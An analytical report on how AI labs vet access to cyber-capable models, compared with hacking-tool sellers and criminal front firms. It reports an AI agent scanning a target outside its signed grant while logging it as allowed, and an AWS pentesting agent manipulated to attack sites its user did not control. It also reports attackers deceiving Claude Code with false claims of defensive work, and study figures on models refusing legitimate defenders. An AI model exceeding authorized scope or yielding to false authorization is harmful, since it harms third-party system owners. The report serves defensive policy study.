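OpenAI has since changed how it defines the cyber abuse it forbids. The August addendum lists activities, including exploitation, credential theft, evasion and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on a network), but makes an exception for authorized testing, which involves all of them. By November the help pages defined abuse as compromising an information system "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization," including by dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent. This definition is worded much like the CFAA's and likewise depends on consent, which OpenAI usually can't see.

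**The customer's own staff.** Only the customer's personnel with a valid need may use the access, and the customer is responsible for everything they do with it. The customer must report suspected misuse at once, and may not share the access with outsiders or sell it to them without OpenAI's written consent. A bank that hires a testing firm therefore can't lend the testers its Daybreak login without that consent. Anthropic has a similar rule, under which an outside testing firm applies for its own access.

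If the customer breaks the addendum and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover what OpenAI has to pay, including reasonable legal fees. This indemnity has no cap, because the liability limits in OpenAI's main services agreement don't apply to the addendum. Government bodies that can't lawfully agree to an indemnity are exempt.

Suppose the bus company's testers had used Daybreak on the shared server and copied the dentist's files, and the dentist sued OpenAI. If that use broke the addendum, the testing firm would have to cover all of OpenAI's costs from the lawsuit. A big consultancy's lawyers will notice that this liability has no cap and probably insist on strict internal rules, which may be the clause's main benefit. A three-person firm could agree to the same clause and go bankrupt if it had to pay. The clause does nothing to stop a criminal who applied in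 someone else's name, and it gives the dentist no new legal claim.

OpenAI may, at its sole discretion, suspend or end access without a refund, or demand more documents. Anthropic reserves a similar right if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither promises the 14 days' notice and chance to answer that Singapore normally gives a firm before revoking its license. A lab can justify acting faster, because a firm misusing a model could do a lot of damage in two weeks. But an honest firm cut off by mistake in the middle of a test would have no regulator to appeal to.

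### Access through cloud companies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell Claude through their cloud platforms, but Anthropic still decides who gets looser safeguards. A cloud customer applies to Anthropic and links its cloud account by running a command that shows it is an administrator of that account. This technical proof of control is much stronger than a signed statement, but it covers only the account from which the customer will use Claude, not the systems the customer wants to attack.

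Anthropic's CVP requires by default that people be able to review automated safety alerts, which Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't yet support. For now, organizations can join the program on Bedrock only if they already have an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules. On other platforms, the CVP requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can look for misuse.

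OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock too, with GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red. The August addendum also applied to Bedrock customers, attached to a services agreement written for Amazon's platform. Buying through a cloud company therefore doesn't exempt a customer from either lab's approval.

### What governments do

Governments take part in these programs as reviewers, as customers and as partners in testing.

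Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government," which it says is why these reviews take longer than those for Red Team Access. Its help page doesn't name the agency or explain whether officials can veto an applicant. Officials could plausibly know things Anthropic can't, such as whether a company has a contract to test a power grid. In that respect the arrangement resembles Britain's CHECK scheme. Anthropic's process is less comfortable for applicants outside the US. A Spanish grid operator, for example, would presumably have to accept that American officials might learn which parts of its own network it plans to attack.

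Anthropic also worked with the government on Glasswing's June expansion. SiliconANGLE noted a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access too.

OpenAI has separate terms for government customers, called Government Trusted Access for Cyber. The August version limits approved users to lawful, authorized defensive work for an approved government mission, a government system, or infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. Contractors may use the access only for that work. For example, a defense company with access for an agency's network would need ordinary Daybreak approval to test its own products. The November form therefore asks whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports one.

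OpenAI's government terms forbid offensive operations, gaining unauthorized access, improving malware and stealing data. These terms are stricter than American law. The CFAA exempts police and intelligence work, so an agency could hack a suspect's server without violating the CFAA and still break its agreement with OpenAI. Few outsiders could tell whether this had happened, but OpenAI might be able to if the agency used its models.

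In June 2026, according to ITPro, OpenAI said it was working on cyber testing, evaluation and standards with government bodies in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and that it had a growing partnership with the UK. This work covers what models can do and how to measure it, but not which applicants get access.

### Where each requirement comes from

Most of the labs' requirements have precedents in the security industry. The table matches each one to the most similar industry practice and shows whether the lab can check that an applicant meets the requirement or has to take the applicant's word.

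| Requirement | Used by | Industry practice it resembles | Checked or attested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID, sometimes with a selfie | Both | The named testers in rules of engagement | Checked |
| Company name and registration | Both | Singapore's license application | Checked |
| Offensive certifications | Anthropic | Exams that clients use to choose testers | Can be checked with the issuer |
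| Accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE authority listing | Anthropic | Accreditation and peer sponsorship | Can be checked in public registers |
| CVE credit or public research | Anthropic | A bounty hunter's public record | Can be checked, though the quality varies |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report | Anthropic | Singapore's security condition for licensees | Checked by an outside auditor |
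| Redacted statement of work, report or reference | Anthropic | The testing contract | Partly, if the reviewer can reach the client |
| Background checks on staff | Anthropic | Vetting under Britain's CHECK scheme | Attested |
| Company-controlled devices and outbound network controls | Anthropic | The security sections of a services agreement | Attested |
| Hardware login key | OpenAI, for individuals | Ordinary corporate login security | Checked by software |
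| Approved internet addresses | OpenAI, for GPT-6 Cyber | The testers' addresses in rules of engagement | Checked by software |
| Confirmation that each test is authorized in advance | Anthropic, for in-house and government teams | The authorization letter | Attested |
| Promise to test only systems one owns or has permission to test | OpenAI | The scope clause | Attested |
| Uncapped indemnity | OpenAI | The indemnity in a services agreement | Neither; it takes effect after a claim |
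| Stored data and monitoring | Both | The client's logs and a licensed firm's records | The lab sees the model's side itself |

Software checks have the least precedent in security testing and may be the most useful addition to it. A client can't disable a tester's laptop when she exceeds the agreed scope, but a lab can cut off her access to the model. The lab can also detect a missing key or an unfamiliar address without waiting for a complaint, while clients and regulators mostly learn of such lapses from reports, if at all.

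The labs' requirements draw less on the rules of engagement than on any other standard document. Anthropic asks for the team's name and size, and OpenAI asks where requests for its strongest model come from. But neither company's published entry requirements include the list of addresses testers may attack.

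## How well has vetting worked where it has been tried?

Companies that sell hacking tools to penetration testers have screened their customers for more than a decade, which makes them the closest precedent for the labs' approach. The evidence is lopsided, because reporters write about attacks in which criminals used these tools, but usually nobody else finds out when a seller turns a criminal away. The known cases therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show how vetting tends to fail.

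### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program for the stage of an attack after the break-in. A tester puts a small component called a Beacon on one computer in the client's network, then uses it to control that machine and reach others. Raphael Mudge's company, Strategic Cyber, began selling the program in 2012. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, says the program's early distribution was carefully controlled, with vetted buyers and high prices.

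Strategic Cyber screened every sale and trial request, asking whether the organization had a plausible use for the product. The trial version had weaker features. The licensed version marked the files it generated so that investigators could trace them to a customer. Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, has similar controls. It also checks foreign buyers against US sanctions lists and reports every foreign sale and trial to the US government.

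The screening caught at least one impostor. Someone claiming to be a detective in a small-town police department used a real government email address to ask for a trial. The company had no doubts about the department's identity or location, but its reviewers refused because they couldn't see why a small police force would need such a tool. A few days later, an oddly written follow-up arrived from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that someone had hacked the department's printer and phoned the police to warn them. An identity check alone would have let this applicant through. The labs also ask about purpose when they have applicants describe their security work.

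Criminals and state hackers got the software anyway by downloading trial copies and cracking them, which removed the seller's built-in restrictions, according to Recorded Future. Britain's National Crime Agency says pirated copies have been known since the mid-2010s as the "go-to" intrusion tool for people planning an attack. The agency adds that the legal version comes with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the pirated copies.

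Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware spread with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Attackers also used cracked copies against the government of Costa Rica and, in 2021, against Ireland's public health service, where they took over more than 80% of the IT system before demanding a ransom. Microsoft estimated that hackers had tried to infect about 1.5 million devices with such copies in two years. Groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran used them too. The team behind Cobalt Strike (2021) conceded that "inevitably it will occasionally be misappropriated," though misuse was by then more than occasional.

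Fortra could refuse new customers but couldn't switch off cracked copies, so it went after the servers criminals used to control their Beacons. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organizations use to share information about threats, to disrupt those servers. The three didn't know exactly who the criminals were. They relied partly on copyright law, because the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. They asked internet providers to take the servers offline.

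A year later, in the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency and police from six other countries acted against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the instances (86%) were offline. Police and companies had worked on the operation for more than two and a half years and shared over 730 pieces of intelligence.

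Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports an 80% drop in cracked versions of the software. The drop took two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra also told reporters that it had seized more than 200 malicious domains and had cut the time between finding a criminal server and shutting it down to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

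Fortra sells Cobalt Strike and produced the figure itself. Criminals who lose one tool can switch to another, and several capable ones are free, so a fall in Cobalt Strike use doesn't prove that attacks fell. The figure is still decent evidence that persistent takedowns work against a particular tool. Vetting deserves little of the credit, because the fall began eleven years after the first vetted sale and followed a court order and an international police operation.

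### Brute Ratel and Nighthawk

Chetan Nayak, a former red teamer at the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant, released Brute Ratel, a rival to the hacking tool Cobalt Strike, in December 2020. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*, he checked each buyer's business and work history, required an official business email address, and took payment only by bank wire. He also reserved the right to cancel a license and help the police if a buyer misused the tool.

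By July 2022, the security company Sophos had found Brute Ratel in a ransomware attack. Nayak said a disgruntled employee of one of his customers had leaked the license, according to NetSec.news. Vitali Kremez, who ran the intelligence firm AdvIntel, said former members of the Conti ransomware gang were setting up fake American companies to get licenses, SC Media reported. Both accounts may be true, which would mean that Nayak's vetting approved some criminals and also did not prevent a leak by an employee of a real customer.

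SANS points out that Nayak could still revoke a license at that point. He lost that power over one version in September 2022, when someone uploaded a full copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware and shares them with researchers. Nayak blamed a competitor, MDSec. BushidoToken's *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (2022) calls the accusation "unfounded and disproven", and nobody has publicly identified the uploader. A Russian-speaking group then cracked the copy so that it ran without an activation key, and it spread across the main criminal forums.

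Many people expected Brute Ratel to become the next Cobalt Strike, but it didn't. Gallagher, in *The Phantom Menace*, looked at detections on computers that Sophos protects from September 2022 to March 2023. He found fewer than 20 distinct detections of Brute Ratel outside security tests, against thousands of Cobalt Strike. He suggests several reasons:

- Researchers got the leaked copy as easily as criminals did, and they quickly taught security products to recognize it.
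- Some criminals disliked its interface and saw no reason to switch.
- Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were free and still worked.
- Nayak's efforts against further cracking may have limited newer versions to people who could hide behind a front company.

Only the last of these explanations would mean the seller's controls worked, and Gallagher's data can't separate it from the others. Prices on criminal markets give it some support. Sellers there asked $4,000 for a recent version, about $1,000 more than Nayak charged, and criminals would have little reason to pay extra for something they could easily buy from him. Sophos may also have missed some attacks, because its products blocked some Brute Ratel files as generic malware without identifying them as Brute Ratel.

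MDSec, the British competitor that Nayak accused, sells a tool called Nighthawk under tighter rules. The company had watched criminals abuse other companies' products for years before it began selling its own in 2021. MDSec's *Nighthawk* names shell companies as a known risk, so MDSec asks who ultimately owns each buyer, where the users are, and what they plan to do. It sells at least three seats at a time, and only in countries that its British export licenses cover. It usually meets buyers in a two-hour video demonstration, and marks each build so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer. It doesn't send out trial copies, so customers who insist on trying the product do so on MDSec's own computers.

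MDSec, which sells Nighthawk, said it had seen no abuse of the tool, but it was not a neutral source and was responding to an article that predicted abuse. It also accepted that people can crack any licensing system. Its rules seem to reflect a fair understanding of how attackers had obtained similar tools, getting Cobalt Strike through trial versions and Brute Ratel through front companies.

Vetting gave defenders some time, which helps only if they use it. Cobalt Strike was on the market for a few years before pirated copies became criminals' usual choice, and Brute Ratel for about nineteen months before it was found in a ransomware attack.

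### Why a hosted AI model is easier to control

Once a buyer installs Cobalt Strike on her own computer, the seller can do little. Users of Claude or GPT-6 Cyber never receive the model, and instead send requests to computers that the lab or a cloud company controls. MDSec's trial lab works on the same principle.

| | Tool that the buyer installs | Model that the lab hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the buyer's computers | On the lab's or a cloud company's computers |
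| If the seller withdraws approval | A cracked copy keeps working | Requests stop working |
| What the seller can record | The sale, and perhaps a mark in a file that a victim finds later | Requests and answers, if the lab stores them |
| What a thief needs | One copy | A working login, for as long as it lasts |
| What the seller can't take back | The tool | Anything the model has already written |

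Suppose a seller discovers that a customer is a front for a ransomware gang. Fortra would have to find the gang's servers and persuade internet providers in several countries to take them offline. An AI lab could close the account the same day, leaving the gang with no copy of the model to crack. The lab could also search the gang's past requests to learn what it was planning and whom to warn.

The lab can search only the data it has kept, and Anthropic exempts some CVP members from data retention. It can still filter their requests as they arrive, but if one of them turned out to be dishonest, Anthropic would presumably have much less evidence to give the police.

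Closing an account also doesn't undo work already done, so the gang would keep any working exploit the model had written for it. And the lab keeps this advantage only if nobody steals the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole them could run the model on their own hardware, and the lab would be in the same position as Fortra with a cracked copy.

### Firms and people with good papers

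The tool sellers mostly worried about whether a buyer was a real security company. Several criminal cases show that a company can look like one and still hide criminal activity.

FIN7 was a criminal group, mostly from Russia and Ukraine, that stole payment card data from restaurants, hotels and shops. US prosecutors who charged three of its members in 2018 said it had taken more than 15 million card records from over 3,600 business locations in the United States alone. It recruited through a company, Combi Security, that claimed offices in Russia and Israel and advertised penetration tests. Combi's website listed several of FIN7's American victims as clients.

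Some people who answered Combi's job advertisements seem to have believed the work was real, at least at first. Fedir Hladyr, who became FIN7's systems administrator, admitted in his plea agreement that he had joined through Combi and quickly realized it was part of a criminal enterprise. He stayed, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

In October 2021 the research company Gemini Advisory reported that FIN7 was recruiting again under the name Bastion Secure. Bastion offered technical staff about $800 to $1,200 a month. A source who applied passed an interview and practice tasks, then got access to what Bastion called a client's network. Nobody showed the source any document in which that client agreed to a test. Gemini's explanation was that a salaried employee who thinks he is a tester costs far less than a criminal partner who expects a share of the ransom.

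The applicants could have protected themselves by asking for the authorization letter. A lab reviewing Combi Security could have made a similar check. Combi had skilled recruits and a website describing its services, but a phone call to any company on its client list would probably have exposed it.

Some criminals work at legitimate security firms. In 2025 US prosecutors charged Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, who negotiated with ransomware gangs for the company DigitalMint. Both jobs involved helping organizations that criminals had hacked, including ransomware victims. According to the prosecutors, the two men and a third man used the BlackCat ransomware to attack American companies in 2023, and one victim, a medical device maker, paid them more than $1 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring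 to commit extortion, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

A reviewer who checked either man's employment in 2023 would have found a well-known firm, a real job and a good reason to want a powerful security tool. Prosecutors didn't accuse the employers of taking part. A background check finds past misconduct, so it wouldn't catch a professional who commits a first offense.

A third problem is that a firm can be exactly what it claims to be and still work for a client the lab would not accept. In February 2024 somebody posted internal files from i-Soon, a registered Chinese security contractor, on GitHub. The contracts, product manuals and staff chats showed a fairly ordinary company, where staff complained about pay, that hacked foreign governments and other targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In March 2025 the United States charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese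 police officers. Prosecutors said the company billed its customers between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and also trained police to hack for themselves.

i-Soon had staff, revenue and a company registration, and its customers consented to everything it did. The owners of the inboxes had not. A lab that asked only whether the firm was real would have approved it.

### What the AI labs have reported

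In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty organizations, succeeding in a few cases. The operators told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive tests. They didn't have to prove this because they said it in conversation, not in an application. The case is better evidence for vetting than against it, because a lab that relaxes its filters only after checking a user's identity would not accept such a claim as proof.

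The campaign's methods have since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports similar methods among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. When a model supplies the skill, admitting one dishonest beginner to a higher tier becomes a more serious mistake.

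One attacker in that report complicates the case for using bounty records as a credential. The attacker stole data from companies, extorted them, and claimed to have collected genuine HackerOne payouts of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Unlike the Uber payment, these would have been ordinary bounties. Two payouts fall far short of a five-year record, but they could look respectable in an individual bounty hunter's application.

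The September report also describes how criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. At least at first, the company running the model would have seen traffic that appeared to come from the paying customer.

#### The Mythos leak

The best-known failure so far involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. A handful of people in a private Discord group began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. One member had access through a job at an outside contractor. The group worked out where to find the model partly from information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an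 AI training company.

The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg reported on the group later that month. A person familiar with the matter said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own.

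David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. That is a good argument against approving large groups of users, though this leak came through a contractor, not one of those companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but that doesn't follow from the Discord case, in which access depended mostly on one insider's login.

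In this case, hosting the model let Anthropic cut the group off without a court order and left nobody in the group with a copy to pass on. But Anthropic had to notice the group first, and the group used the model regularly for weeks. Brute Ratel's vetting lasted nineteen months before the tool appeared in a known criminal attack, while the limits on Mythos failed within a day. The people who got into Mythos, however, were apparently curious and not criminal. The restricted release still gave defenders a head start. By the time of the leak reports, Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix 271 weaknesses in Firefox.

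#### The missing numbers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it has rejected from the CVP or Daybreak, or how many approved users it has removed for misuse. The nearest figures cover other groups. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but they came from across its services, not from the CVP.

Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, and for most of the period only a small set of organizations had access to Mythos. The finding also excludes any misuse that Anthropic didn't detect. The attackers it caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus and did serious damage with them, including one who stole data from thousands of organizations that were customers of a single software company.

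OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts the verification fault in Daybreak Blue affected, or whether any of their owners misused the access.

Outsiders could judge these programs better if they knew the rates of confirmed misuse among approved users and among similar users without approval. Cloud providers, certifiers and tool sellers have never published comparable figures either, so the labs could easily do better than the industry they are copying.

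### Which controls address which failures

The cases have five main causes, and some belong in more than one row. The Mythos group, for example, used an insider's access and then shared it.

| Cause | Cases | Lab controls that address it | Who could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | The police printer; the 2025 attackers who posed as security staff | Photo ID, live selfie, company-domain accounts, evidence from public registers | Someone using a real person's hacked account |
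| Sham firm | Combi Security, Bastion Secure, the front companies that bought Brute Ratel | Business registration, accreditation, certified testers, client references | A front with real staff and a plausible history |
| Dishonest insider | The employee who leaked Brute Ratel; Goldberg and Martin; the contractor in the Mythos case | Background checks, limits on users, company-controlled devices, stored data | A first offender |
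| Leaked access | Cracked Cobalt Strike; the stolen AI key | Hardware login keys, short-lived API keys, approved internet addresses, account closure | Whoever acts before the lab notices |
| Real firm with an unacceptable client | i-Soon | Questions about whom the work is for | A firm that hides its contracts |

The labs are best able to limit leaked access because they can enforce controls through software. A key that expires after seven days would have cut the ShinyHunters affiliates' three weeks of access to one at most, and the Red Team tier allows no API keys in the Claude Console. Tool sellers had no comparable control once a copy leaked. These controls would have been less effective against the Mythos group, because one member had a genuine login to share. Rules that restrict work to company devices and limit outbound traffic make such sharing harder.

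Those rules apply to customers, but the Mythos group got access through a supplier. Labs use outside companies to test models before release, and those companies' employees may get access earlier than any vetted customer. A lab that asks a three-person testing firm for background checks should ask at least as much of its own contractors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages about their access programs cover applicants, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the labs ask this of their contractors.

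The most useful check against sham firms may be to ask who ultimately owns the buyer, as MDSec does and the labs could. A front company can pass Anthropic's basic business check because its registration is real. An owner's name can be false, but it gives a reviewer a person to investigate and may connect several fronts that look unrelated. CREST accreditation and FIRST membership are also harder to fake than a registration.

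Anthropic has considered the risk from firms like i-Soon. In an October 2026 version of its program page, it says it considers whether a government could compel an organization to hand over access and whether the organization might pass the capabilities on. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's form also asks about government ties. These questions are sensible, but they depend mostly on honest answers. They also affect many lawful contractors in democratic countries, whose open work for such customers may count against them.

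Dishonest insiders are the hardest to stop. The user limit and the named-team rule in Red Team Access reduce the number of people who could abuse it, but neither would have excluded Goldberg, whose job was to work on ransomware cases. Suppose a responder like him had approved access to a model in 2023 and asked it for help getting into a company's network. The request would have looked much like the rest of his firm's traffic. The stored conversation could have helped convict him later, but to stop him at the time, the lab would have needed to know which companies had hired his employer.

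## Can a lab tell whether a particular target is authorized?

A lab also rarely knows whom an honest tester works for, or what the client has allowed her to attack. In the bus company's test, the operations director signed for 40 internet addresses, but three led to machines owned by the company's hosting provider. Suppose the testing firm has a lab's approval for offensive work, and its tester uses an AI agent on all 40.

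On June 2 she tells the agent to look for weaknesses at address 12, which the bus company controls. On June 4 she sends the same instruction for address 39, the server that the bus company shares with the dentist and the florist. The two requests come from the same vetted account and differ only in the address. A safeguard classifier correctly labels both as penetration testing by a testing firm.

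The lab could find some clues. A public registry would show the hosting provider's name beside address 39, and the login page at address 40 would probably carry the provider's logo. But many lawful tests involve rented servers, so a provider's name proves little. Once the tester is inside the bus company's network, the lab would no longer have even these clues, because internal machines use private addresses that many other networks also use.

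Many requests don't mention a target. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a setup guide for approved customers, suggests that they test their access by asking for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a common building block of websites. OpenAI intends customers to run this test on their own machines, but it can't tell from the request alone where they will run the code.

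### When a user claims to have permission

The tester could tell the model that the bus company has agreed to the test. A thief could type the same sentence, so ideally the claim would not change the answer. But *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused more often when users claimed authorization. The data were 2,390 exchanges with legitimate defenders at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

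| Type of request | Refused with a sign of authorization | Refused without one |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The researchers then had the requests with signs of authorization rewritten to remove those signs but keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may signal to the model that a request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often invent justifications.

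The rewriting test is the best evidence because the tasks stayed the same, although the rewriting sometimes changed more than the claim. In one published example, it also replaced training "our cyber athletes" with improving "our skills". The 50% figure is much weaker evidence because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both an attack word and a sign of authorization, and about five of those were refused.

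Campbell and colleagues also counted loose phrases such as "our network" as signs of authorization, and their software overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 responses, it marked 50% as refusals, while human reviewers marked 35%. The data contain no requests from criminals, so the study couldn't test whether the models treated false claims of authorization differently from true ones. Newer models may also behave differently.

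The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 made a similar claim, and it seems to have helped them. A typed claim can make a model either more or less likely to comply, whether or not the claim is true, so evidence of consent has to come from outside the conversation.

### What the labs ask for now

Both labs rely mainly on the customer's general promise to test only with permission, and OpenAI makes Daybreak customers responsible for staying within the approved scope. The steps in its onboarding guide don't include a list of targets.

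A lab may learn little about a particular test from such a promise, even if the promise is honest. *Red Team Rules of Engagement* covers the in-house red team at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers. The team needs no prior approval to attack any system that GitLab manages, so GitLab could truthfully tell a lab that its tests are authorized in advance. But testing outside systems that GitLab uses often requires their owners' permission, and an employee's work laptop is off limits unless the employee agrees. A lab with only the general promise wouldn't know which employees had agreed.

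Sample documents have a similar limit. A redacted statement of work from a job for a shoe shop last November is not evidence of authorization to test the bus company's addresses in June.

Stored data help after something goes wrong. If the hosting provider complains on June 9 that someone broke into address 39, a lab with stored requests could search for the address and find the tester quickly. The same records would have been little use on June 4, because they didn't show that the provider had never agreed to the test. Anthropic stores program members' data by default and is developing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that will let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI decides on data retention separately from Daybreak approval.

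### Separate approval for client work

Anthropic distinguishes internal use, which is security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, from external use, which is work for customers and needs separate approval. A firm must register each customer service or product separately, and Anthropic aims to decide on each in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval can lose its place in the program.

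| Type of external use | What customers receive | Who directs the model | Status under the October 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | The firm's staff | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Results from a defensive tool, without the model's raw output | The product, within set limits | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
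| Unconstrained product | Fuller access, such as typing their own prompts | The customer, in many cases | Not yet available |

These categories depend on who the work is for, not who owns the target. Bug bounty research counts as internal use if the researcher works independently and follows the bounty program's rules, even though the systems belong to another company.

The bus company's testers would apply as a managed service. They would describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. They would also name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic's published requirements don't ask for clients' names or target addresses, so the approval wouldn't distinguish address 39 from address 12.

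OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It doesn't let customers use ordinary Daybreak access for security services they sell, and directs them to a partner program. Partners can offer product integrations, which give their customers selected outputs, or managed services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. TrustedSec, which published new contract language after the Iowa arrests, announced on October 8 that it had joined the program and planned to use OpenAI's models in its consulting work.

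OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists "defined testing scopes", logging and human oversight among the safeguards that may apply to partners. The testing scopes are the closest thing to a check on targets in either lab's published rules. But OpenAI says partners and their customers set the boundaries of each engagement, and doesn't mention checking who owns the systems.

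#### Why finished outputs lower the risk

In August 2026 Anthropic said it treats these arrangements as safer because direct access, which it considers the riskiest kind, lets a malicious user steer the model toward harm. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. For example, someone using a patching tool that runs Mythos in the background cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic applied the same idea to Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes.

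This argument is strong for patches, which are mostly useful to people who run the software. It is weaker for penetration tests, because the report is a list of ways to break in. Suppose a thief hires the testing firm and claims a rival's servers as his own. He gets a report on how to attack his rival without ever using the model. Anthropic's rules put a professional between him and the model, but that helps only if the professional checks who owns the servers.

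### Ways to check consent itself

To check consent for each target, a lab could ask for proof of control, compare the target with published bounty scopes, require a digitally signed grant of permission, or rely on an outside body that holds the client's authorization documents. Companies already ask for proof of control, but the other three methods are still proposals or prototypes for AI labs.

#### Proof of control

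Several companies that sell automated penetration tests won't attack a website until the customer proves control of it. One is AWS, whose Security Agent is an AI tool that runs the tests itself. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, a customer can add a code to the domain's record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, or place a file containing the code on the web server. For a private network, AWS checks that the domain name leads to a private address. F5's *Verify Application in Web App Scanning* describes similar DNS and file checks.

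A lab could do the same for cloud accounts. The administrator of the account under test could run the kind of command that Anthropic's cloud customers already run to link their own accounts.

These checks take little effort when the right person is available. A testing firm would need its client to add the code, which is useful because it requires someone at the client to take part. When neither a DNS entry nor a file is possible, a person has to check. *How to Verify Ownership of a Target*, by the penetration-testing company Astra, gives a wait of up to 12 to 24 hours for this.

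But controlling a website is different from owning the machine it runs on. The bus company could pass the check at address 39 by putting a file on its own site, although the hosting provider had not agreed to anything. It would probably pass at address 38 for the same reason, and fail only at address 40, the provider's own login page. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* treats verification as proof that the customer is "authorized to run security tests," which overstates what the check shows in a case like this.

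AWS's check also covers subdomains when the customer verifies a domain by DNS or file. If the bus company sold tickets through a subdomain that led to another company's servers, verifying the main domain would let the agent attack those servers too. Customers who can't complete the check can write to AWS and explain why they are authorized, in which case AWS is again relying on the customer's attestation.

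A dishonest user may also be able to fool the check. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), a report from the security advisory firm IANS, describes how the researcher Richard Fan got AWS's AI pentesting agent to test websites he didn't control. Fan concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards. IANS recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action.

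AWS can refuse to test an unverified website because its own agent carries out the attack. A lab could enforce such a rule only where its software controls the test. If the tester asks for an exploit and runs it from her own laptop, the lab can't enforce the rule.

#### Published bounty scopes

If bug bounty programs published their scopes in a standard format, software could easily check the target in a request against them. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published access rules describe such a check.

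This would help only with owners that run public programs, and the bus company has none. The lab would need an up-to-date list, since an owner may remove a server from it at any time. It would also have to read the rules on banned methods. An entry covering every subdomain could include an outside firm's servers, which the owner can't authorize anyone to attack.

#### Grants signed by the owner

An authorization letter could become a signed file that software checks. Dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, designed one for AI testing tools. It names the client, the tester, the engagement, the permitted systems and the most dangerous action allowed. Before each action, the tool must confirm that:

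- the signature is valid
- the time falls within the permitted period
- nobody is reusing an old grant
- the grant is for this copy of the tool
- the target and the action fall within the grant
- they also fall within the tool's own settings

An AI agent can narrow this scope during a test but can't widen it. Dos Santos, who wrote the open-source testing tool NeuroSploit, tried the idea there. The tool rejected grants that someone had altered or signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and removed from its scope a machine that the grant didn't cover. But when the grant didn't cover the main target, the tool scanned it anyway and logged the start of the job as allowed. Dos Santos reported this failure and rated the tool's enforcement as only partial.

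Another weakness is that the prototype's signature uses a secret key that the client and the tester may share, which would let a dishonest tester sign her own permission. Dos Santos recommends that the client keep a private signing key and the tool hold a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

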